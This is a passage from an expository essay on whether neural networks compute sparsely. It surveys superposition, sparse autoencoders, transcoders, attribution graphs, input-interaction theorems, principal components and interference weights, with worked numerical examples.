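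Raw activations seem to count against the claim that trained models compute with few active parts, since at many points in a language model nearly every activation is non-zero on every input. Some supporters reply that these dense activations are mixtures of a few internal features, which a researcher can separate. Others ignore the network's internals and measure how its output depends on combinations of inputs. The two kinds of evidence are independent, so either could fail without the other failing.

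### Five features in two dimensions

The reply about mixtures rests on superposition, in which a network's internal features outnumber its dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks, which had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore the list:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f is the list of feature values, x is the list of activations, and f′ is the restored version of f. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b contains a constant that the network learns for each feature.

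In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of varying importance in only two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

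In an opposite pair, one feature pushes an activation up and the other pushes it down. When only one is active, an activation of 3 means the first feature is 3, and −2 means the second is 2. If both are active with these values, the activation is 1, and the network wrongly reconstructs the first feature as 1 and the second as 0. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that as the features become rarer, ReLU recovers almost all of their variation, while a purely linear method always misses at least half of it.

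The pentagon works similarly. The network reads off a feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of the angle between them), and non-neighbouring directions by −0.81. The readings below assume that every active feature has strength 1.

| Active | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
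| Feature 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and then applies ReLU, the first row becomes 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. The feature is right, but the value is too small. In the second row, only feature 2 is nonzero, and it wasn't active. No other method could correct this mistake, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same activations as feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62.

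A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Among 20,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, very probably no pair overlaps by more than 0.2, and a typical overlap is about 0.03. However, the overlaps of the active features add up. With k random features active at strength 1, the interference when reading any other feature is typically about √(k/1,000). That is 0.1 for 10 active features, 0.5 for 250, and 1 for 1,000, which is as large as the signal.

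### From toy networks to real ones

Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, a sparse explanation would describe the larger network, in which every feature has its own neuron. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, features that are common or important, or that need high accuracy, tend to get directions that overlap less with those of other features, while packing rare features together causes less error.

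The toy networks show what training does with sparse features, but the researchers made those features sparse by design. The experiments don't establish that language or images also give real networks sparse features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which is some evidence for superposition. But Shi and colleagues point out that this also happens when the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, two features in two dimensions, rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, would each activate both neurons without superposition.

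Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Some of the toy networks computed absolute values in superposition, but Shi and colleagues report a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network needs more width to compute all the tasks than a layer needs to store only the answers. Counting how many features fit into a layer may therefore overstate how many the network can compute with.

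### When a sparse code can be recovered

Even if a network stores a few active features as a sum of directions, a researcher may be unable to tell which features were active. In the pentagon, two different sets of features gave the same activations. Ruling this out for up to k active features requires that, in any set of 2k directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. Among any three directions in a plane, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, so a researcher can be sure which features are active in the pentagon only when there is just one.

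This condition guarantees a unique answer but not a practical way of finding it. A standard method from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, picks the code with the smallest total strength among all those that reproduce the activations. It certainly finds the true code if

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

where k is the number of active features and μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, ignoring its sign. For the pentagon, μ is 0.81 and the limit is 1.1, so again only one feature may be active. For the 20,000 directions with overlaps of up to 0.2, the limit is 3, so the formula guarantees recovery for only two active features.

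That guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features, and most combinations are easier. Shi and colleagues explain that, with well-chosen directions, the number of dimensions needed for this kind of optimisation grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. For a single linear map that has to read every combination correctly, the number grows nearly with the square of k. If 50 out of 100,000 features are active, optimisation would need around 380 dimensions and the linear map around 2,500, leaving out constant factors.

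All these results assume that the researcher knows the directions, but in a trained network the researcher has to estimate them together with the codes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder attempts both. It has an encoder, which turns the activations x into a longer list of latents z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

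Each column of W_dec is a direction, and each latent states how much of that direction to add. Training searches for the weights and constants that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty scaled by λ. An autoencoder with more latents than activations could copy its input perfectly with a dense code, which the penalty discourages. Researchers usually also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

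The penalty has a side effect. Suppose one feature is active with a true strength of 1. The sum (1 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the latent comes out at 0.9. Three common variants avoid this shrinkage by controlling the number of active latents instead of their size:

- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so that the average is k but a complicated token can have more.
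- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the thresholds and penalises the number of active latents.

Suppose the encoder gives one token the values 9, 8 and 7 and another token the values 3, 1 and 1. With k = 2, TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and one of the 1s for the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 3. JumpReLU keeps the same four values if every threshold is 2.

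An autoencoder's sparse code is weak evidence that the network is sparse, because the autoencoder was trained to produce sparse codes. The evidence would be stronger if a few latents could reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, but in practice autoencoders generally lose some information. Guarantees from compressed sensing don't settle the question either, because the favourable one applies to a full optimisation on each input, whereas an encoder is a single linear map followed by a simple cut-off. Researchers therefore need separate tests of whether the latents match anything the network uses.

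### Attribution graphs

Latents in one layer say nothing about how the network gets from its input to its answer. Attribution graphs, the method behind the diagram of "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin", link latents across layers. They usually rely on transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. A typical procedure has five steps:

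1. Train a transcoder for each MLP layer.
2. Run the model on one prompt, replacing each MLP layer with its transcoder.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and every other non-linear step at the values they had on this prompt.
5. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later latent and to the output.

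Freezing makes the model linear for this one prompt, so a latent's input is a sum of contributions, like the loan applicant's score. Suppose a latent has a strength of 2 and adds a direction that, after the layers in between transform it, has an overlap of 0.3 with the direction a later latent responds to. The link between the two latents then has a weight of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The error terms make the copy exact, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that it matches the original model only on the given prompt, because a different prompt would need different errors. In the graph, an error node has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so it affects the answer but the graph does not explain it. *CodeCircuit* (2026) has one error node for each layer and token position, and sums their influence to estimate roughly how much of the computation the latents fail to explain.

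The complete graph is too big to read. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* start with the 7,500 most influential latents. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a common pruning method that keeps the latents that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, and the links that together account for 95% of the effect of all links. The pruned graph can still be large. *DifFRACT* (2026) used similar settings on 86 graphs for the image generator FLUX.1. The median pruned graph had 310 nodes for a latent in the part of the model that handles the image, and 493 for a latent in the part that handles text.

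*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automating part of the grouping that researchers otherwise do by hand. After grouping, a five-box diagram may come from a graph that has hundreds of nodes and already omits a fifth of the influence on the output. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to some tokens and not others, because the procedure takes the attention patterns as given.

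### Interactions between inputs

The evidence from inputs needs no dictionary. Most of it comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose lead authors include two researchers named Ren, Jie and Qihan. They hide some of the inputs, record the output, and repeat this for every combination. They then calculate what each set of inputs adds beyond its smaller subsets, a quantity that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in game theory:

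I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the network's output when only the inputs in T are visible, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, give the example of the words "take it easy", which mean "calm down" only when they appear together. Suppose a network scores how strongly a text conveys that meaning:

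| Visible words | Score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| take | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| it | 0 | 0 |
| easy | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| take, it | 0.1 | 0 |
| take, easy | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| it, easy | 0.4 | 0 |
| take, it, easy | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The last interaction, the part of the score that requires all three words, is 2.0 − (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.4) + (0.1 + 0 + 0.4) = 1.4. The score of any row is the sum of the interactions of all the sets within it. For "take, easy", this is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6.

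This match is exact for every network, but it tells us nothing about them, because any list of eight numbers can be rewritten in the same way. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, seriously considered whether interactions are only a mathematical transformation. Finding that most interactions are close to zero would be informative, because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets and the formula doesn't require their interactions to be small.

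### Why there might be few interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that a network has relatively few large interactions on an input if three conditions hold:

- No interaction involves more than M inputs, where M is smaller than n.
- On average, the network's confidence rises as more inputs become visible.
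- The confidence doesn't collapse when inputs are hidden. If it averages c with m inputs visible, then with a smaller number m′ it averages at least (m′/m)ᵖ × c, for some constant p.

With p = 1, for example, half of the words must give at least half of the confidence on average, and with p = 2, at least a quarter of it.

The proof bounds the total effect of all interactions of a given size. Suppose the three-word interactions sum to 6, and an interaction counts as large if its effect is at least 0.1 in absolute value. If they all have the same sign, at most 60 can be large. But if positive and negative effects cancel so that the sum is only a tenth of the total of their absolute values, as many as 600 could be large. The theorem is therefore useful only where cancellation is limited.

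The group tested the conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights. They chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences, which gave 1,024 subsets per sentence. Confidence rose steadily with the number of visible words in 85 to 90% of the sentences, depending on the model, and p averaged between about 0.9 and 1.5. The limit on size hardly restricted the interactions, because they set M to 9, which excluded only the interaction of all ten words.

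An interaction counted as large if it had at least 5% of the strength of the strongest one. By this standard, the models averaged between 29 and 51 large interactions per sentence, while the theorem's upper limit ranged from 184 to 293. The models were much sparser than the theorem requires, so it explains only part of their sparsity. They were also fairly sparse on sentences that broke the second condition, averaging 43 to 80 large interactions, although the theorem does not cover those sentences.

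Li and Zhang had found similar numbers, about 20 to 80 large interactions per input, in networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. A tic-tac-toe board, one of their cases, has nine squares and therefore 512 subsets of squares. They also tested whether the interactions were more than a mathematical transformation. When they trained two networks for the same task, between 50% and 95% of the large interactions in one were also large in the other, compared with less than 5% for sets chosen at random. When they trained a network on wrong labels, interactions recurred less from input to input, which suggests that the interactions reflect something networks learn about the task.

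### What counts as a hidden input

A network needs a value for every input, so "hiding" a word or a pixel means replacing it with a baseline, such as an average value or a blank. The number of interactions depends on the baseline, much as the length of a credit explanation depended on the reference person.

Jie Ren and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as on the network, and they adjust the baselines to make the interactions sparser. On data about television news, they let each baseline move by at most a tenth of the input's standard deviation, and even these small shifts usually left fewer strong interactions. The interactions match the network's outputs exactly for any baseline, so the match can't show which baseline is right.

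The researcher also decides what counts as one input. The language model experiments used ten selected words, and some of the shape experiments used hand-labelled parts such as "front wheel". Finding 30 interactions among ten selected words leaves the number in the full text unknown.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The group's latest version of the theorem, in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), replaces the three conditions with two. Average confidence must still rise as inputs become visible, and it must rise smoothly. The group reports that both conditions hold for most inputs. Positive and negative effects also cancelled only to a limited extent. The sum of the effects was more than a tenth of the sum of their absolute values in 97% of cases for language models and 87% for image classifiers.

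A second kind of interaction has an effect if at least one input in the set is visible. Without it, a simple rule such as "any blue patch suggests sky" would need a separate interaction for every combination of patches. Across image classifiers, shape classifiers and language models with up to 14 billion weights, the average number of large interactions ranged from 10 to 79 and didn't depend much on model size.

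Hundreds of interactions just below the threshold could still add up to a large effect. To test this, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 strongest interactions and used them to predict the outputs for all the masked versions of each input. The predictions accounted for 99.7% of the variation. This is good evidence that a short description exists, but their method was designed to find one. When an input has ten parts that can be masked, there are 2,048 possible effects and only 1,024 outputs to match, so many different sets of effects fit equally well. The method selects the set whose effects have the smallest total size.

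The sparsity may also be weaker in networks that have memorised their data. Interactions among many inputs grew stronger in an image classifier once it began to overfit. Over 70% of the effect of single inputs was common to this classifier and a second one trained on different pictures, compared with only about a third of the effect of six-input interactions.

Researchers at Berkeley have found sparse interactions in much longer inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 inputs at once. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, whereas SPEX identifies that the two words matter as a pair. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), trains a set of decision trees to imitate the language model and then reads the interactions off the trees. For film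 reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms predicted the model's output as well as all the terms in the trees did. Because the trees can hold only a limited number of interactions, this result shows that a sparse approximation works well, but not that all other interactions are zero.

Kang and colleagues object to Harsanyi's formula because it amplifies noise. Calculating the interaction of ten words requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if each output has a small independent error, the error in the result is typically 32 times as large as the error in a single output. They use a Fourier transform instead, in which every term is an average over all the masked versions, so the errors mostly cancel.

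### Does a sparse output mean a sparse computation?

The choice between the two formulas also affects which functions look sparse. Suppose a network reports whether a list of ten digits contains an odd number of ones, and all ten are ones. With zeros as the baseline, Harsanyi's formula gives each digit an interaction of 1, each pair −2, each set of three 4, and so on up to −512 for all ten digits, so all 1,023 non-empty sets have a nonzero interaction. In the Fourier version, the same function needs only a constant and one other term. Qihan Ren and colleagues list this function among the cases that their theorem doesn't cover, because confidence doesn't rise steadily as digits become visible. Yet a program can compute it very simply, by flipping a switch each time it reads a one.

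A network with few interactions can still be dense inside. Elhage and colleagues note that one can multiply a model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at its input) by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by the inverse, without changing the model's outputs. The interactions also stay the same, but a sparse embedding would usually become dense. Qihan Ren and colleagues say the sparsity they found comes from the task, not from sparse weights or sparse internal features. Their theorem therefore supports short explanations of which inputs mattered, but gives no reason to expect a small circuit.

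Butler and colleagues likewise treat finding which combinations of inputs matter as a first step toward explaining how the model computes with them. But they also examined part of the model itself by switching attention heads on and off instead of words. On multiple-choice questions, they could remove more heads from Llama 3.1 8B when they accounted for interactions between heads than when they scored each head separately. This is direct evidence that the model can do without some of its heads on those questions, but it doesn't show what the remaining heads compute.

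## The argument against: a learned computation may have no short description

Sceptics of sparse explanations point out that ordinary training has no penalty for each factor used, unlike the search that produced the small scoring system for loans. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, so a connection that improves the predictions by one part in a million can stay, and the learned computation may be a sum of very many weak contributions.

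Developers often penalise the squared size of the weights, but this can spread a computation out further because squaring favours many small weights over one large one. In the search for counterfactuals, squaring likewise favoured small changes to several inputs.

Most functions have no short description. With ten yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no functions, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of up to 100 bits. A trained network isn't a random function, since its data have structure, but given these counts, anyone who expects it to have a short description needs a reason.

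Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, often assume that those computations have short descriptions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field is guided by the "belief" that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) defines the field's methods as techniques for "succinctly explaining" what networks do.

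A method designed to return a short list of factors will do so even when the behaviour depends on many. Suppose 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.1% of some behaviour. A method that reports the top ten will then account for only 1% of it. In another network, the top ten might account for 95%. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the lists alone, so the researcher also needs to report how much of the behaviour each list covers.

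### Structure in the data or in the algorithm

A sparse code can reproduce a network's activations exactly and still describe them using features that the network doesn't use in its computation.

Critics of sparse autoencoders illustrate this with an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into a few quantities, such as size and furriness, and its later layers draw from those quantities alone. In a version with two quantities, each on a scale from 1 to 10, the activations might be:

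| Request | Size | Furriness | Active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 9 | 2 | "giraffe" |
| Bear | 8 | 9 | "bear" |
| Mouse | 1 | 6 | "mouse" |
| Frog | 1 | 1 | "frog" |

An autoencoder with four latents can reconstruct all four rows with one active latent each. Describing a row by size and furriness takes two non-zero numbers, so a penalty on active latents favours using one latent per animal. But the later layers have no separate procedure for bears. If a researcher set the size to 5 and the furriness to 1, the network would draw a bald, medium-sized animal, and a list of the four animals would not explain how.

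The usual experiment, strengthening the "bear" latent, might not expose the mistake. It moves the activations towards large and furry, so the drawing looks more like a bear, which seems to confirm that the network has a concept of bears. To find the real variables, the researcher would have to think of changing furriness alone. The latents would still match real patterns in the requests, because people ask for certain animals and not for the combinations in between.

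Defenders of sparsity reply that language models are different because they do many unrelated tasks. One task might need an animal's height, another the mood of a Latin verb, and another the type of a variable in a program. Few of these matter at a time, so the model's variables for each task are rarely active, even if they are all active during that task.

The limited size of the dictionary also pushes training towards shared variables such as furriness. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents could give 50 latents each to 327 tasks, but if it used 1,000 for the animals in each drawing task, it could cover only 16. The sparsity penalty pushes training towards separate latents for each animal, and the argument doesn't settle which effect is stronger. One partial check is to train an autoencoder on a network with random weights, which receives structured data but has learned nothing. If the defenders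 are right, a researcher could quickly name the task but might still need 50 variables to explain how the network does it.

### Neurons or principal components

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, may represent images compactly but not sparsely. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* that single neurons are poor units for explaining the network, because it distributes its representations over many neurons.

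They compared neurons with principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most from image to image. Each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, at right angles to those before it. Dey and colleagues made three comparisons:

- **Variance.** In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations. Reaching 80% with neurons took 2,782 of them.
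- **Ablation.** They removed components or neurons one after another, starting with those that varied most, and measured the network's accuracy. In most layers, removing components did more damage.
- **A user study.** For each component or neuron, 22 participants saw two rows of pictures. One was in order along that direction and the other was shuffled, and participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. On average they did better with components in every layer.

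Principal components by definition capture the most variance for any given number of directions, so the first comparison could not have favoured neurons, and only the size of the gap is informative. The ablation result was not guaranteed in this way, so it is better evidence that the components matter to the network. The user study shows that people can see an order in the pictures, but not that they can predict what the network will do.

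The number 42 also depends on the 80% threshold. In *NISP* (2017), a study of how to prune networks, capturing 95% of the variance in a later layer of AlexNet took 2,234 of 4,096 principal components. Some of the remaining variance may not affect the classification, but a researcher who stops at 42 components assumes that it doesn't.

Neurons are not arbitrary units either. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports an experiment that randomly rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer, which need not change the network's outputs. Fewer distinct visual concepts lined up with the new axes than with the original neurons. This is compatible with the later user study, because neurons could be easier to interpret than random directions but harder than principal components. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes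 principal components as lacking interpretability, which it calls "a major bottleneck". The user study is evidence against that for AlexNet, and Dey and colleagues limit their advice to networks like it.

A principal component is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, and a typical picture has a non-zero value on nearly every component. A description with 42 components is short compared with one that lists thousands of neurons, but most of its terms are used for every picture, as size and furriness are in the drawing network. The study is evidence against explanations that name a few neurons, but it doesn't show that AlexNet has no short description.

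### Counting the connections in a small model

Another way to test for sparsity is to write out every connection in a model and count how many are useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) does this for a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters.

The model stores each of its 4,096 tokens as a list of 256 numbers, and reads its predictions from 256 numbers too. Multiplying the list for "IN" by the list that reads out "E", entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the direct effect of "IN" on the score for "E". This is a virtual weight: the model doesn't store it, but behaves as if it did. Turner and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through attention. There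 were about 331 million. (A correction term covers what the transcoder gets wrong, and the count leaves it out.)

Some of these connections exist only because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions. The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for such connections, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In this case, other contributions to the output outweigh the connection.

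Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the score: a direct path from the current token and its position, a path through attention and a path through the MLP. The direct path favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". The model gets the answer right because "E" is the one continuation that all three score fairly highly. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this:

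| Next token | Direct | Attention | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mrs | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| ely | −1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| ATION | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |

An explanation that listed only the strongest contribution from each path would not mention "E". Sceptics have this kind of computation in mind, where the answer comes from moderate contributions that agree.

### Effective weights and helpful weights

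To separate useful connections from interference, Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, they estimate it as

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where s is how active the source is, p is the probability the model gives the target token, and the average runs over the training text. Suppose a weight of 2 comes from a token that makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text. If the model gives the target a probability of 50% whenever that token appears, the effectiveness is 0.0005. If the probability is 0.01%, it is 0.0000002, which is 2,500 times smaller, though the weight is the same. This is how a large weight such as the one from "IN" to "utions" can have almost no effect.

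Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when a weight is removed, so a harmful weight, whose removal improves the predictions, has negative helpfulness. For most weights, helpfulness takes far more computing power to measure than effectiveness, so Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights and estimated helpfulness for random samples.

They then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.01 nats typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1%.

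| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss | Fall in probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 | 7% |

At 99%, when the number of weights left was close to the original number of parameters, performance was much worse.

Most of the virtual weights are therefore nearly useless, which favors a sparse explanation, but many are still useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent passed a statistical test, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model. About 2.4% of the weights (8 million) would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (45 million) would account for 99%. Even the smaller set has nearly three times as many weights as the original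 model has parameters.

Ranking weights by effectiveness does sometimes lead to a short explanation that the largest weights would not reveal. One transcoder feature was active at line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, but these were misleading because a second set of position weights, acting through attention, almost exactly cancelled them. The most effective weights were negative ones from other kinds of white space. Attention indicates that the text is code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to spaces and tabs.

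The number of helpful weights doesn't measure the length of the shortest possible description. All 331 million virtual weights can be computed from the original parameters and the transcoder, which together form a much shorter exact description, although nobody can read it. The study's description also had to cover every text, whereas an explanation of one prompt needs only the connections active on that prompt. Researchers turned to attribution graphs for single prompts partly to avoid interference weights. The result supports the sceptics' doubts specifically about reading a whole network like a computer program by looking at its connections one at a time.

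### Worst-case guarantees for sparse stand-ins

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff formally study the narrower question of how far a sparse substitute can differ from the layer it describes. They examine sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open language models. Their premise is that if a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning, and the model treats both versions alike, the active latents should stay mostly the same.

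For each test sentence, they chose a target word and paraphrased the text before it. They recorded the activations at the target word for every paraphrase, and noted the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges define a box around the original activations. A substitute is δ-equivalent to its layer on that box if

largest difference in any coordinate ≤ δ, for every point in the box

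Ladner and Althoff prove that their algorithm is sound, meaning that whenever it certifies a value of δ, the difference is no larger than δ anywhere in the box. Its estimates are cautious, so the true maximum may be much smaller. The proof covers one layer at a time. They hope to chain the layers into a guarantee for a whole model, but the boxes don't yet fit together. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, the box was about five times too small.

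A certified upper limit shows only that a substitute's error is no larger than the limit, so a high limit doesn't prove that the substitute is inaccurate. Attacks can show inaccuracy by searching the box for points where the difference is large. In GPT-2, both the limits and the differences found by attack grew in later layers, so cautious estimates don't fully explain the growth.

The attacks also changed which latents were strongest. Ladner and Althoff compared the top 20 latents before and after, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either, so ten shared latents would give an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The average overlap was 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoder and 0.79 for its transcoder when the box came from replacing a single word with a synonym. It fell to 0.13 and 0.54 when the box came from rewriting the whole sentence. One attack removed every latent related to the sense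 of a word that a safety reviewer would have been looking for.

These attacks may overstate the problem for real text, because a box contains every combination of coordinate values, including many that no sentence produces. If one paraphrase gives the activations (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). GPT-2 also changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-word paraphrases, so a faithful explanation would have to change in some of those cases.

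Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to keep the worst-case difference small cut the certified limit by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active latents from 74 to 14, so better worst-case accuracy didn't require a denser code. But the retrained autoencoder reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well, and the certified limit nearly tripled in very small boxes of a fixed size. Even after retraining, only two or three of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

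Ladner and Althoff's proof therefore applies only to particular substitutes. It doesn't show that a layer has no accurate sparse description, and their retraining results suggest that better descriptions than the current dictionaries exist.

### How defenders reply

One reply is that an explanation can leave a lot out and still serve its purpose. The developer who learned that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" didn't need the rest of the computation. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by adding edges, so a researcher can choose a small circuit for a rough account or a larger one for a precise account. This works when the researcher knows how much error she can accept, but it works less well for a safety reviewer, because whatever the explanation omits may be dangerous. Ladner and Althoff point out that even an accurate substitute might have no latent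 for an unsafe feature.

Another reply is that the computation may be sparse in a vocabulary nobody has found yet. Turner and colleagues suspect that no other way of ranking the weights would do much better with the same tokens and features, but that the model could be sparse in different terms. For example, it might sort tokens into languages or parts of speech and apply a few rules to these groups. If 100 tokens that end words all lead to the same 100 tokens that begin words, the current vocabulary needs 10,000 connections, while a vocabulary with two groups needs one connection and two lists of members. Their transcoder also had several features that responded to unrelated things, so a better transcoder was possible.

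Researchers are already trying other ways to describe what a network computes. Some split its parameters into components so that only a few are active on any given input. Others train transcoders whose latents have few connections, or train the model itself with sparse weights.

The claim that a better vocabulary would yield a short description is hard to refute, because failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Turner and colleagues make the claim more testable by specifying that a good vocabulary would let researchers discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful, leaving a sparse, helpful set. The description's length must also include the definitions of its terms, as it did for the lender's "shortfall". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations by their total description length, and gives a condition under which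 simpler representations are guaranteed to produce better explanations. It also concedes that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

A single tiny model is weak evidence about large ones. Turner and colleagues chose it because measuring helpfulness takes so much computation. They trained it on about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when they stopped, so longer training might have changed which weights were useful. A larger model has more dimensions, which could reduce interference, but it also has more features to store in them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Those weights are easy to discard, but nobody has measured how many of the rest are helpful.

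## How sparsity is scored, and what the scores miss

Researchers can disagree about whether the same attributions are sparse because the common scores measure different properties. None of these scores measures whether an explanation is right, so researchers usually pair them with a measure of accuracy. But a program trained to produce short explanations can score well on both sparsity and accuracy without explaining anything.

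### Scoring the refused loan

Ignoring signs, the refused applicant's eight attributions have sizes of 2.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0. Six are non-zero, so L0 is 6. L0 treats job tenure, at 0.1, the same as credit history, at 2.4. In a neural network hardly any attribution is exactly zero, so researchers often count only those above a threshold, and the count depends on the threshold. Here it is 5 with a threshold of 0.15 and 3 with a threshold of 0.55.

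Entropy needs no threshold. One divides each size by the total, 4.6, to get its share p, and then calculates

H = −Σ p × ln p

| Input | Size | Share | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit history | 2.4 | 0.522 | 0.339 |
| High debt | 0.8 | 0.174 | 0.304 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.130 | 0.266 |
| A late payment | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.241 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.136 |
| Short job tenure | 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.083 |

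The last column sums to an entropy of 1.37 nats. A list of n equal attributions has an entropy of ln n, so this explanation is as concentrated as one with e^1.37, or about 3.9, equal attributions. This is its number of effective inputs.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, is 0 when all the sizes are equal and approaches 1 when one input has everything. With the N sizes sorted from smallest to largest, it is

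G = 1 − 2 × Σ (cₖ / total) × (N − k + ½) / N

For the loan, the multiplier N − k + ½ falls from 7.5 for the smallest size to 0.5 for the largest. The non-zero products add up to 0.55 + 0.9 + 1.75 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 7.1, so G = 1 − 2 × 7.1 / (4.6 × 8) = 0.61. The highest possible G with eight inputs is 0.875.

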